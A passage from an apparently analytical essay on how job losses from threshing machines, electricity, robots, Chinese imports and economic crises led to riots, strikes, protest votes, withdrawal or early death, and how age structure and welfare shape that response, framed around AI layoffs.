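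In *The French Are Like That*, Campani (2026) criticises foreign commentators for explaining the revolt by French character and so passing over what the protesters want. Something similar happened in Hong Kong in 2019, when Chinese state media blamed unaffordable housing. Housing was a real problem, but the protesters' five demands were all about the extradition bill, the police and the right to vote.

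### Opposition to data centres

Americans who oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, are at least protesting against part of the AI industry. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, describes signs against data centres in the Philadelphia suburbs as part of a spreading anger over AI layoffs, which she puts at more than 115,000 jobs in 2026. But the objections she lists are local. Residents blame data centres for noise, strained water and electricity supplies, and utility bills that have risen by up to 267% in five years in some areas. The environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich, who has collected nearly 4,000 complaints from across the country, says she does not oppose data centres in principle.

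This opposition has had more effect than many marches. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted 142 local groups in 24 states and estimated that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The groups mostly work through planning hearings, petitions and local elections, which take an evening and suit homeowners of any age. Garekar reports that law enforcement agencies in Philadelphia have nevertheless warned that extremist groups could attack data centers.

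Anger about jobs could still be part of the opposition to data centres. Garekar notes that AI layoffs are spread thinly, unlike the factory closures that hit particular Midwestern towns, so people who lose their jobs have no closed plant to gather outside. A data centre is a visible target, and a council can refuse it. If anger about jobs were the main motive, opposition should be strongest where employers have cut the most jobs, and it should continue after a company agrees to pay for its own power and water. If residents are mainly concerned about noise and bills, as they say, opposition should be strongest next to the sites and fade once the company has dealt with both problems.

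## Natural experiments: what machines and lost jobs did to riots, strikes and votes

It is hard to tell whether Americans who oppose data centres are angry about jobs, but the motive of English farm workers in 1830 was clearer. They asked farmers to destroy their threshing machines, and when the farmers refused, they broke or burned the machines themselves. Economists have studied that revolt, and later shocks from electricity, robots and Chinese imports, as natural experiments, in which something outside people's control, such as the soil or the route of a power line, determines which places face a change. Comparing places within one country also avoids many of the problems of comparing countries as different as Niger and Sweden.

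### The Swing riots

In England around 1800, labourers spent the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husk, by hand. This work provided up to half of their winter income. One worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-driven machine, and about ten times as much with a water-driven one. After 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and farmers bought more of them. Labourers who lost this work lost wages that might have kept them from rioting.

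The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. They were named after Captain Swing, a mythical leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting, attacks on officials and machine-breaking. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put down the revolt, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

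Historians have long disagreed about how much machines contributed to the unrest. Rival explanations include a poor harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, competition from Irish migrants and resentment of the system of poor relief. In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors argued that others had greatly exaggerated labourers' fear of machines. Most of the 3,000 incidents were indeed not attacks on machines.

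Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, studied the role of threshing machines in riots across 9,674 parishes of England and Wales. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, usually in notices of farms for sale or to let, and added machines named in official surveys of agriculture. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one. In 1834, unemployment was no higher in summer where farmers had machines, but it rose more there between summer and winter, as one would expect if the machines took winter work.

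They then estimated

riots in a parish = a + b × (threshing machines) + controls,

with controls for population density, the share of people working in agriculture, the ratio of men to women, and the distance to the nearest newspaper and to Elham, the village where the riots began. The estimate of b was between 0.35 and 0.39 extra riots per machine. The average parish had only 0.31 riots, so this is a large effect.

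### Heavy soil as an instrument

The ordinary estimate could be too low if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit. Heavy clay soils were hard to work, so farmers grew wheat mostly on lighter land, and parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Clay itself was not a reason to riot, and parishes with heavier soil had similar levels of unrest before 1830, as well as similar population density, occupations and spending on poor relief.

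A parish entirely on heavy soil had about 0.034 fewer machines than one with none, and about 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then

riots per machine = 0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4.

The figure is 6.6 after allowing for differences between regions. The instrument scores 16 to 18 on the strength test, well above the usual minimum of 10 and far higher than in Ludwig's rainfall study.

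The instrumental estimate is about 17 times the ordinary one, a suspiciously large gap. Besides farmers' caution, Caprettini and Voth point to missing data as an explanation. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these, about 11%, had an advertisement that mentioned one, so the researchers' records probably miss most of the machines in England.

Machines missing from the records bias the two estimates in opposite directions. About 5.3% of parishes had a recorded machine. If these were only 11% of the parishes with a machine, then roughly 47% of all parishes had one, including 44% of those that the study treats as having none. Comparing the two groups would then show only a little over half of the true effect, and correcting for this would raise the ordinary estimate from 0.35–0.39 to roughly 0.6–0.7.

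The instrumental method instead overstates the effect of machines. The data capture soil's full effect on riots but only about a ninth of its effect on machines. Dividing the first by the second gives riots per recorded machine, which is about nine times the number per actual machine. Correcting for this lowers the instrumental estimate from 6.4–6.6 to about 0.7. On this rough calculation, missing advertisements could explain nearly all of the gap, and a machine caused somewhat less than one riot.

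Even so, the instrumental estimate is probably too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, and at 6.4 riots each they would account for 0.40 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that occurred. At the low end of the margin of error, about 3.2 riots per recorded machine, machines would still account for almost two-thirds of all riots. The poor harvest of 1830 is one possible reason. It may have hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others whether or not they had machines, and a check on unrest before 1830 could not detect that.

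### Land, factory towns and poor relief

The link between machines and riots was strongest where labourers had little else to live on. Enclosure, the conversion of shared land into private farms, had taken away the pasture where many of them kept a cow or a few sheep. The link was strong in parishes with more enclosure than the median and much weaker in the rest.

Nearby factory towns weakened the effect of machines on riots. Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance to the closest of 15 manufacturing centres, and in the nearer half of parishes a machine's effect on riots was only a third as large. They interpret this using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, in which unhappy people can either leave or protest. A labourer who could find work in a Lancashire mill had less reason to riot. If AI cut demand for labour in most occupations at once, workers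 would have fewer other jobs to move to.

An earlier policy brief, *Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018), adds that the link was also weaker in parishes that gave more generous relief to the poor. All three findings come from comparisons that don't use soil as an instrument, because it becomes too weak once the sample is split. Parishes near factory towns probably also paid higher farm wages, so proximity to the towns may not fully explain the weaker link there.

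The riots had lasting effects. According to the brief, farmers in riot areas afterwards avoided installing new machines of any kind, and people took out more patents the further they lived from the violence. Caprettini and Voth also cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck linking the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites extend the vote when they fear revolt. But the Act did little for the rioters, since most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

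### How young England was

England in 1830 had a young population. Birth rates did not begin their long fall until the 1870s, so each generation was larger than the one before it, as in youthful countries today. Because every parish in the study was in the same young country, the comparison shows what machines did in a young society but not whether an older society would have rioted less.

Some of the rioters may have been in their thirties or older. Parishes with fewer men relative to women in 1801 had more riots in 1830. Caprettini and Voth take a shortage of men as a sign that a parish sent many to the Napoleonic Wars, and they suggest that returning soldiers played a part in the unrest. A man who was 18 at the battle of Waterloo in 1815 was 33 in 1830, and most veterans were older. This evidence is indirect, because the study has no data on the rioters' ages.

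### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

Sweden was also young by today's standards when electricity reached its countryside, but workers responded very differently. *More Power to the People*, by Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, studies strikes in 2,470 parishes between 1900 and 1920. The state had built large power stations at two waterfalls, Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and connected them with a main line. The 192 parishes along that line got power because of their location. In 1900, before the line existed, they were much like other parishes and had a similar number of strikes.

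Joining the line raised the number of strikes in a parish by about 11% and the number of workers taking part by about 42%. The true percentage increase in strikes was probably larger, because the study adds one to each parish's count before taking logarithms and most parishes had no strikes. Strikes for higher pay rose by about 10%, and strikes against pay cuts or layoffs by only about 3%. Of more than 5,600 strikes in the data from 1891 to 1920, just two were openly about blocking new technology.

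Electricity had created jobs. The labour force in the connected parishes grew by about 11%, and the share of medium-skilled workers rose. The extra strikes came from industry and services, where employers needed more workers. There was no clear increase among farm workers, whose share of the labour force fell. Molinder and colleagues conclude that workers went on strike more because electricity had strengthened their bargaining position.

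English labourers could not have gained much by striking in the winter of 1830, because farmers no longer needed them. The form unrest takes therefore seems to depend partly on whether a machine makes workers more or less necessary. If AI raised demand for some workers, such as electricians who wire data centres, one would expect them to strike for more pay. People whose work AI had taken over would need another way to apply pressure.

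Some Swedish unrest was violent. In 1908 employers brought in British strikebreakers, and 20-year-old Anton Nilson bombed the ship in Malmö harbour where they were living. The official strike statistics do not record violence, so the study cannot show whether electricity affected it.

### Robots and the radical right

Recent studies of displaced workers mostly look at votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, examined 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They found that people more exposed to industrial robots supported radical-right parties more, even after allowing for hostility to immigrants, cultural conservatism and the effects of globalisation.

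Measuring exposure is difficult, because a robot may already have changed a person's job. A man who lost his place in a car factory and now cleans a restaurant would seem safe from robots if researchers looked only at his current work. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, an earlier version of the research, explain their solution. They use employment patterns from the early 1990s to predict which jobs a person would probably have had before most of the robots arrived:

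exposure = (national growth in robots) × (sum over all occupations of [chance of having that job × how easily machines can do it]).

The chance of having each job depends on a person's age, gender, education and region. In an invented example, a 30-year-old man without a degree in a car-making region has a 50% chance of an assembly job that scores 0.8 for ease of automation and a 50% chance of a restaurant job that scores 0.4, so he scores 0.6. A graduate in the capital might score 0.2. If the number of robots in the country grows by 10%, their exposures are 0.06 and 0.02. The man's score is the same whether he works in the factory, works in the restaurant or is unemployed.

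The research cannot show whether older or younger people react more strongly to robots, because age is one of the ingredients of exposure. In the 2019 version, Anelli and colleagues leave age out of the controls for this reason. If one age group favoured the radical right for unrelated reasons, some of that preference could therefore appear as an effect of robots. Stanig does say that younger people are among those affected. In an interview with Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, he includes young people who cannot find the kind of stable factory job that someone like them would have had a generation earlier. German research that the 2019 paper cites also found that robots reduced the number of factory jobs open to newcomers. (Ageing countries also tend to install more robots, so age structure may affect the size of the shock itself.)

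Surveys find that workers at risk from automation want the government to do more about inequality, which is a reason to expect them to support the left and its promise of redistribution. According to Dolan, exposure to automation also raised support for the radical left, but by much less. The 2019 paper found no gain for left-wing parties in general and perhaps a loss for the mainstream ones. It suggests that voters no longer believe governments can afford generous compensation, and that weaker unions have left the traditional left with fewer ties to factory workers. The nationalist promise to protect a familiar way of life may also appeal to these workers. In one experiment it cites, people chose to dismiss more immigrant workers when layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring.

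Some of those affected take no part in politics. The 2019 paper found that exposure reduced people's satisfaction with democracy and their belief that they could influence politics. Summarizing the research, the Institute for the Future of Work reports that the radical right gains mainly among people who fear a decline in status, while those already in hardship become more apathetic. Measuring discontent by protest votes therefore misses some of the people who lost most.

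A political reaction does not require mass unemployment either. Bekhtiar (2025) compares the far-right vote in Austria with the country's employment figures from 1975 to 2020. The share of the population working in manufacturing fell from 16.9% to 10.8%, while the share with any job rose from 56.8% to 66.1%. Trends over the same decades cannot prove a cause, but they may help explain why Cantoni and colleagues found only a weak link between national unemployment and protest.

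### Chinese imports and American elections

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and many American factories closed. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues measured each local labour market's exposure to this competition by weighting the growth of Chinese imports in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs. To exclude changes caused by American demand, they used only the growth that came from China's rising capacity to export. They compared heavily exposed places (the 75th percentile) with lightly exposed ones (the 25th).

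Between 2002 and 2010, turnout among registered voters rose by 2.6 points more in the heavily exposed places. The probability of electing a Republican to Congress rose by 11.8 points more, and by 2016 the probability of electing a conservative Republican had risen by 13.2 points more. Moderate Democrats lost the most. The Republican share of the congressional vote hardly changed overall, but the party seems to have gained votes in close districts. From 2000 to 2008, its share of the presidential vote rose by about 0.9 points more in heavily exposed counties.

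Exposure to imports made counties with a white majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans and other counties more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Imports surged after 2001, but exposure had little effect on which party won seats until 2010. Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong though not definitive, and several estimates are only just statistically significant.

The main results use age only as a control. The regressions for presidential elections, for example, include the share of each county's population in nine age groups. Differences in age therefore do not explain the findings, but the results do not show whether the same loss of jobs had a larger effect in older counties than in younger ones. They also describe places, not individuals. If young workers left after the factories closed, the remaining electorate would have been older, and a county's vote could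 have changed even if no voter changed their mind.

Anger can still change policy when people express it by voting instead of protesting. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that members of Congress from exposed districts became more likely to support protectionist trade bills. Autor and colleagues also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as much and everything else had stayed the same.

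Robots and imports may have different effects in the long run. In comments published by Bocconi University, Colantone points out that import competition ruined entire industrial districts, while the firms that buy robots are usually successful and produce wealth that a government could redistribute. Firms that adopt AI might also produce such wealth, although the European results suggest that voters do not always believe it will be redistributed.

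### Whether young societies riot and old ones vote

Together, these cases seem to show that labour shocks lead to riots in young societies and protest votes in old ones.

| Place and period | Population | Could the affected workers vote? | Demand for their labour | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1830–32 | Young | Hardly any | Fell | Riots |
| Sweden, 1900–20 | Young | Most men, from 1911 | Rose | Strikes |
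| United States, 2002–16 | Mature | Nearly all citizens | Fell | Votes and turnout |
| Western Europe, 1999–2015 | Mature | Nearly all citizens | Fell | Votes and attitudes |

The studies measured different outcomes, as the last column shows, and this is a problem for the conclusion. Caprettini and Voth counted riots, while Autor and colleagues and Anelli and colleagues looked mainly at voting. A riot in an Ohio town after its factory closed would not appear in the American data. There was probably no large wave of such riots, since Cantoni's data show no rise in protest in mature democracies over those years, but unrest in particular towns could be missing from national figures.

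England in 1830 also differed from modern Europe in many ways besides age. For example, labourers without a vote could not express their anger in an election. The French pupils who blockaded their schools in 2026 could not vote either, although they lived in a country with an old population. We cannot use their case to separate the effect of age from the effect of lacking a vote, because they were too young to vote.

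Rural England also had no professional police in 1830, so rioters faced little danger until the army arrived. Incomes were far lower than today, and losing half a winter's pay could mean hunger. Caprettini and Voth note that output per person has since risen more than tenfold in most industrialised countries. The shock was also larger, because farm labourers were the biggest group of workers in most English counties, while robots have directly displaced a much smaller share of workers.

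The difference between the two periods therefore has many parts:

difference in rioting = effect of age + effect of the vote + effect of policing + effect of welfare + effect of income + effect of the size of the shock.

The two periods give only the total on the left. Age could account for all or none of it, and no statistical method can separate the six effects using two cases.

Comparisons within one country are more useful, and they suggest that the other factors matter. Among English parishes that all had young populations, poor relief and nearby factory jobs weakened the link between machines and riots. In Sweden, according to Molinder and colleagues, organised strikes replaced riots and spontaneous protests in the late nineteenth century, as workers began to form unions. Sweden's population was still young, so this kind of change doesn't require an ageing population.

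Welfare may even cause redirection by itself. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asks why people hurt by automation have turned to right-wing populists even in countries that support them with benefits. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that most valued their jobs for more than the pay. One in five workers would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Among workers who expected AI to harm their industry, those who valued their jobs for purpose, community or status became more pessimistic about politics than those who worked mainly for the money.

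If benefits replace lost income but not lost status, they could prevent hunger riots but leave people angry enough to cast protest votes. A young country with a generous welfare state would then show the same pattern as an old one. Jacobs's survey measures what people say they would do, so this remains a hypothesis.

Existing data would allow a better test. The census of 1821 asked for people's ages, though answering was optional, so researchers might be able to check whether machines caused more riots in the younger parts of England. They could also use the American data to check whether the same rise in imports had a different effect in counties with many people over 50. One of the protest databases could supply the missing counts of demonstrations and riots. Fewer protests in older counties would be consistent with ageing either dampening unrest or redirecting it into votes, but a smaller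 change in votes there would be consistent only with dampening.

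## Job crises in ageing societies: Japan, southern Europe, China and the former Soviet bloc

Several ageing societies have lost jobs on a large scale since 1990. Young people lost most in Japan in the 1990s and in Greece and Spain after 2008, while established workers lost most in China's state enterprises and the former Soviet bloc. None of these crises is as clean a test as the spread of threshing machines in England, because much else changed in each country at the same time. But they had effects that studies of voting leave out, such as emigration, withdrawal and early death.

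### Japan's employment ice age

When Japan's property and share bubble burst in the early 1990s, large companies kept the workers they had and hired far fewer new ones. They traditionally recruited permanent staff once a year, straight from school or university, and gave them job security and pay that rose with age. People who were not hired when they graduated rarely got another chance. In 1991 there were nearly three vacancies for every graduating student who wanted a company job, and by 2000 there was one. National unemployment rose from 2% to a little over 5% in a decade, but reached 10% among people under 25.

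The Japanese call people who started work between about 1993 and 2004 the employment ice age generation. The World Economic Forum (2025) puts their number at 17 to 20 million. Many still have part-time, temporary or fixed-term jobs, which in 2023 paid about 70% as much per hour as regular jobs. Men who started work straight after high school earned 6–7% less over the next twelve years if unemployment was one percentage point higher when they left school, according to research by Yuji Genda, Ayako Kondo and Souichi Ohta cited by the Japan Economic Foundation.

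Older Japanese workers were much better protected. According to *The Lingering Effects of Japan's "Employment Ice Age"*, people in their early forties in the mid-2010s earned over ¥50,000 a month, or about a tenth, less than the bubble generation had.

Few of the young Japanese who had lost the careers they expected protested, although they had little to lose by doing so. In 2007 Tomohiro Akagi, a 31-year-old casual worker, wrote in an essay that he hoped for war, because nothing else would shake up a society that had shut him out. In the winter of 2008–09 about 500 people, many of them dismissed temporary workers, camped in a Tokyo park. The Liberal Democrats, who had governed almost without a break since 1955, lost the 2009 election and regained power three years later.

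Many of the ice-age generation stayed in their parents' homes instead, and some withdrew from society. In 2019 the government estimated that 613,000 people aged 40 to 64 were *hikikomori*, people who hardly ever leave home. Some of them had withdrawn because of illness or after retiring, so the job market was only one cause.

*Retirement Crisis Facing Graduates of Japan's Lost Decades* warns that unmarried adults who live with their parents risk poverty once the parents can no longer support them. Others spent too long outside the employees' pension scheme and will have little more than the meagre basic pension. *Japan and the Lost Generation's Looming Pension Crisis* asks who will support them in old age. Their parents' savings may only have postponed the conflict.

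### Greece and Spain after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis hit southern Europe harder and faster. Greek output fell by about a quarter in five years. Spain lost about 3.7 million jobs, nearly one in five. Unemployment in both countries rose from around 8% to more than 25% by 2013. The median age in both was about 41, close to Japan's during its employment ice age.

Young people again lost most. Almost a third of Spanish employees, and more than half of those under 25, had temporary contracts, so employers could let them go cheaply. In 2013 unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 was 58% in Greece and 55% in Spain. These rates leave out students who are not looking for work. Only about 28% of Greeks that age had a job or wanted one, so the unemployed were

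0.58 × 0.28 ≈ 0.16,

or about one in six of the whole age group. In Spain they were about one in five.

Spaniards began occupying city squares on 15 May 2011. One of the groups behind the protest, Youth Without a Future, had the slogan "no house, no job, no pension, no fear". In a poll that summer, a share of respondents equivalent to at least six million Spaniards said they had taken part in some way. Older people joined in, and in Barcelona a group of pensioners called the Iaioflautas occupied bank branches. Greek unions called repeated general strikes. Most marchers were peaceful, but in May 2010 three bank workers died in Athens when protesters set fire to their branch.

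The anger also changed both party systems. Syriza, a left-wing Greek party, rose from under 5% of the vote in 2009 to 36% in January 2015, and the neo-Nazi Golden Dawn went from almost nothing to 7%. Podemos, which Spanish activists and academics founded in 2014, won about a fifth of the vote the next year. Protest and voting went together here. Syriza helped to organise protests, took part in them and called on others to join, any of which makes a protest party-sponsored under the definition in Borbath et al. (2020).

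Family support and emigration eased some of the distress. Most young adults in both countries lived with their parents, and many households depended on a grandparent's pension. The Bank of Greece estimated that 427,000 people of working age left Greece between 2008 and 2013, about 6% of that age group. But Greek governments, under pressure from their lenders, also cut pensions repeatedly, which reduced the support families could give and gave older people a grievance too.

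### China's state-enterprise layoffs

In the late 1990s, China's government set out to shrink its state-owned companies, which had guaranteed jobs, health care and housing for life. The companies dismissed 25.5 million workers between 1998 and 2001, according to the Taipei Times (2002), out of about 110 million people who had worked for the state in the mid-1990s. Wikipedia gives 27 to 35 million for the mid-1990s to the early 2000s.

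China was younger than the other countries in this comparison, with a median age of about 29, but many of the workers it laid off were in their forties and fifties and had missed much of their schooling during the Cultural Revolution. By the government's count, about two-thirds of the 25.5 million laid-off workers found other jobs, which often paid less.

Companies paid laid-off workers monthly allowances and sent many older workers home before retirement age on reduced pay. Workers in Liaoyang, a city in the north-eastern rust belt, called this "false retirement". *Paying the Price*, a 2002 report by Human Rights Watch, describes how a small group there began petitioning Communist Party committees, ministries and courts in 1998 about unpaid wages, forced early retirement and corruption. In the spring of 2002, after years without redress, tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Liaoyang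 and in the oil city of Daqing.

Some laid-off workers in the crowds had not received their monthly allowance of 180 yuan, while retired workers wanted a pension supplement that Beijing had promised two years earlier. Police detained the Liaoyang leaders, and a court later sentenced two of them, Yao Fuxin and Xiao Yunliang, to seven and four years in prison. Workers could not form independent unions, and the protests stayed local. The police counted more protests each year into the mid-2000s, but by then many were about farmland and pollution.

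### Protest and patience in eastern Europe

The end of communism brought a recession deeper and longer than the Great Depression to much of eastern Europe, and many scholars expected mass unrest to destroy the new democracies. In *The Political Economy of Protest and Patience*, Béla Greskovits (1998) asked why eastern Europeans protested less than Latin Americans had a decade earlier. He argued that they turned to informal work and tax evasion, and expressed their anger at elections, where they regularly voted governments out.

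In *Divide and pacify*, a doctoral thesis on Hungary and Poland, Vanhuysse lists the conditions that Greskovits thought had made this patience possible. Eastern Europe had little extreme poverty, educated and fairly old populations, many people living in the countryside, and no living tradition of political violence. Social spending also rose as a share of the economy.

Comparing the two regions supports the argument about age. Vanhuysse calculated the working days lost to strikes and lockouts each year per 1,000 people aged 15 to 64. He used this age group rather than the labour force because governments were moving people out of the labour force, and dividing by a shrinking number would have made strikes look more common than they were.

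| Country | Period | Days lost per 1,000 people aged 15–64 | People over 60 per 100 aged 18–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1980s | 184 | – |
| Brazil | 1980s | 144 | – |
| Sweden | 1990–95 | 47 | – |
| Poland | 1990–95 | 28 | 27 |
| Hungary | 1991–95 | 9 | 34 |
| Czech Republic | 1991–95 | 1 | 32 |

The median age was about 20 in Brazil and Peru and in the thirties in the eastern European countries. But Sweden was older than Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and it lost five times as many days to strikes as Hungary. Among the three eastern European countries, Poland was the youngest and had the most strikes, which fits the argument, but Hungary was older than the Czech Republic and had more strikes. Vanhuysse thinks age fits the differences within the region somewhat better than Greskovits's other conditions do, but a comparison of three countries is weak support.

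### Early retirement and disability pensions

Vanhuysse's own explanation is that governments split up the workers most likely to protest. Steelworkers or miners who feared for their jobs worked side by side, belonged to the same union and wanted the same thing. The Hungarian and Polish governments kept some of them in work, let others lose their jobs, and moved very large numbers onto early-retirement and disability pensions.

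Vanhuysse uses diagrams from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which the benefit of protesting depends on how many others protest. Suppose 1,000 steelworkers face the closure of their plant and a strike is worth joining only if at least 500 take part. If the government pensions off 300 and another 300 go onto unemployment benefit, the 400 who are left are too few. The other 600 could protest too, but they no longer meet every morning, and because they can earn cash on the side, a day of protest still costs them money. The pensioners and the unemployed also now compete for the same state budget.

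A Hungarian law of 1991 let long-serving workers who had been unemployed for six months retire up to three years early. In Poland, women with thirty years of work could retire at 50. Between 1989 and 1996 the number of pensioners rose 22% in Hungary and 35% in Poland, while the number of people paying contributions fell 25% and 14%. The number of pensioners per contributor therefore grew by

1.22 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.63 in Hungary, and 1.35 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.57 in Poland.

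Over seven years, the number of pensioners per 100 contributors rose from about 51 to 83 in Hungary and from 39 to 61 in Poland, although neither population aged much.

Other researchers think the boom was unplanned, the work of inexperienced officials in a hurry. Vanhuysse replies that parliaments made early retirement easier even as its cost became obvious. He may be right about the motive, but the pensions may not have reduced protest. The Czech Republic tightened its pension rules and had the fewest strikes of the three countries, but its employment fell only about 1% between 1989 and 1995, compared with 12% in Poland and 22% in Hungary, so Czech workers had less to protest about. Poland had a pension boom like Hungary's and lost three times as many days to strikes, probably because its unions had a long history of fighting the state.

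Most Czechs kept their jobs, and Hungarians who lost theirs often got pensions, so early retirement looks like one of several ways to prevent unrest.

### Jobs without wages in Russia

Many Russian workers in the 1990s kept their jobs but went unpaid for months. Crowley (2000), in *Labor Quiescence in Post-Communist Russia*, reports that output and real wages each fell by about half between 1991 and 1999, but unemployment was only a little over 11% in May 2000. Firms kept idle workers on their books and often didn't pay them. By late 1998 about two-thirds of workers had overdue wages, on average nearly five months' worth. Some received goods instead of money, including matches, bras, coffins and in one case manure. In a 1996 survey on a University of Strathclyde website, 51% of employees had not received their full pay for the previous month, and in the far north 71% had not.

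Russia recorded 24,185 strikes from 1992 to 1996. Education accounted for 87% of them, and manufacturing and mining together for less than 5%. Crowley gives several reasons why factory workers rarely went on strike. A strike achieves little at a plant with no work. Workers still got a hot meal, child care or a future pension through the factory. After privatisation they also didn't know whom to blame, whereas teachers knew that the state owed them their wages. Workers who did protest often chose desperate methods, such as going on hunger strike, taking managers hostage and, in 1998, blocking the Trans-Siberian railway.

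Crowley contrasts Russia with Indonesia, where students and rioters brought down President Suharto during an economic crisis in the same years. He thinks the outcomes differed because Suharto's family visibly controlled the economy, while control in Russia was scattered. Age could explain the contrast just as well, since Indonesia's median age was about 23 and Russia's about 36, which Crowley does not mention.

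### Early death

The annual age-adjusted rate of premature death among men rose from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000 in Russia between 1990 and 1994, and from 1,090 to 1,773 in Latvia, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* (2026). *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* reports about 7 million excess deaths in the former Soviet states from 1990 to 1995, 4 million of them in Russia. Almost none of these deaths would be counted in data on armed conflicts.

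Alcohol and heart disease were the main direct causes, but scholars disagree about the underlying ones. Some blame cheaper alcohol and the heavy drinking already common in Soviet working-class life. Part of the rise certainly came from deaths among heavy drinkers that Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign had postponed in the mid-1980s. Others blame job losses. Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues (2021), in *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis*, tested this using data from 52 Hungarian and 514 Russian towns. In both countries, more men died in towns that had lost more industrial jobs. In Russia, hazardous drinking also rose with job losses, whether or not alcohol was easy to get.

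Death rates rose most among middle-aged men without a degree. In Hungary the death rate for people in their late thirties was more than 50% higher in 1993–94 than in 1980. In Russia the rate for people aged 40 to 54 rose by 50–60%. Losing a job does not remove the family ties that make people of that age unwilling to protest, so a middle-aged man may keep his grievance at home or turn to drink. No study has followed individuals closely enough to show that the men who died would otherwise have protested.

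Policy seems to have mattered too. Hungary's industry lost a larger share of its jobs than Russia's, yet male life expectancy fell 1.5 years in Hungary and seven in Russia. Scheiring and colleagues suggest that Hungary's social and economic policies offset the harm from its greater job losses. The pensions that Vanhuysse regards as a way to silence workers may also have prevented some deaths.

### Latvia's two crises

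Latvia had severe recessions in both 1992 and 2009, and its people protested far more in the second, although the economic shock was smaller and the population older. Output fell 32% in 1992, and Beissinger and Sasse, in *An End to "Patience"?*, found only three major demonstrations over economic conditions that year, with 3,600 participants. In 2009, when output was 22% lower than two years before, there were thirteen, with more than 50,000 participants, 43 injuries and over 250 arrests. The median age had risen from about 35 to about 41 between the two recessions. Early deaths did not surge in the second recession as they had in the 1990s.

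Beissinger and Sasse argue that economic growth and European Union membership had raised hopes that the recession then dashed. Across the region, protest was also greater where the International Monetary Fund had imposed cuts, many people worked for the state, few trusted the government, and parties encouraged people to march. Estonia, whose population was as old as neighbouring Latvia's, had a similar recession but hardly any economic protest.

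Eastern Europe as a whole did not become restless during the recession. Strikes declined, and demonstrations became a larger share of all protest. In 2007 three-quarters of protesters wanted new benefits, but by 2009 most were resisting cuts. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Class Gap in Protest Participation* reports surveys from 2010 to 2018 in which fewer than 3% of workers in the east had protested, compared with about 7% in western Europe.

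Some of the discontent damaged democracy instead. In *The Hollowing and Backsliding of Democracy in East Central Europe* (2015), Greskovits distinguishes hollowing, in which citizens stop voting and joining parties, from backsliding towards authoritarian rule. Latvia had both. Hungary, where people had been politically active before 2008, had the worst backsliding of the ten countries he ranked, and Estonia, with the least participation, had the mildest. So backsliding did not reliably follow from citizens' withdrawal from politics.

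### What age explains and what the cushions explain

| | Japan, 1993–2004 | Greece and Spain, 2008–13 | China, 1998–2002 | Russia and eastern Europe, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | About 40 | About 41 | About 29 | 32 to 37 |
| Who lost most | New graduates | Young temporary staff | Workers over 40 | Industrial workers |
| Size of the loss | Vacancies per job-seeking graduate down by two-thirds | Unemployment up from 8% to over 25% | 25.5 million jobs in four years | 1–22% of jobs in central Europe; half of output in Russia |
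| Cushions | Parents, casual work | Parents, pensions, emigration | Allowances, early retirement, casual work | Pensions, unpaid jobs, informal work |
| Repression | Little | Riot police | Prison for organisers | Little against strikers |
| Protest and votes | Few protests; one change of government | Mass protest; new parties | Local protests | Few strikes; governments voted out |
| Withdrawal and death | Social withdrawal | Emigration | Poorly recorded | Millions of early deaths |
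| Did jobs come back? | Yes, but fewer good ones | Yes, slowly | Yes, mostly for others | In part, after years |

Age best explains the absence of armed revolt. Russia in the 1990s is a harder test of this explanation than Japan or Spain, because it was poor, its state was weak and weapons were easy to get. Apart from a few days of fighting around the parliament in Moscow in October 1993, its only war was in Chechnya, where the population was much younger. Among the former Soviet republics, the deadliest war for control of a government was in Tajikistan, which had a median age of about 18. But Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan were nearly as young and had no such war, and Georgia, with a median age of about 31, also had a war over its government.

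Japan and Spain had similar median ages, and young people lost most in both, but millions of Spaniards occupied squares while few Japanese protested. Age does not explain this difference, and the speed of the losses and how easily people could blame someone for them are better explanations. Japan's losses built up over a decade through thousands of separate hiring decisions, whereas Spain's came within a few years and its government then cut spending in public view.

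Pensions and family support explain more of the calm, but they depend partly on age structure. An old country has a large pension system that can move workers into retirement, and a young person there is more likely to have living grandparents with a pension and few siblings to share it with. Ageing may therefore reduce unrest both by leaving fewer potential rebels and by giving the unemployed someone to live with.

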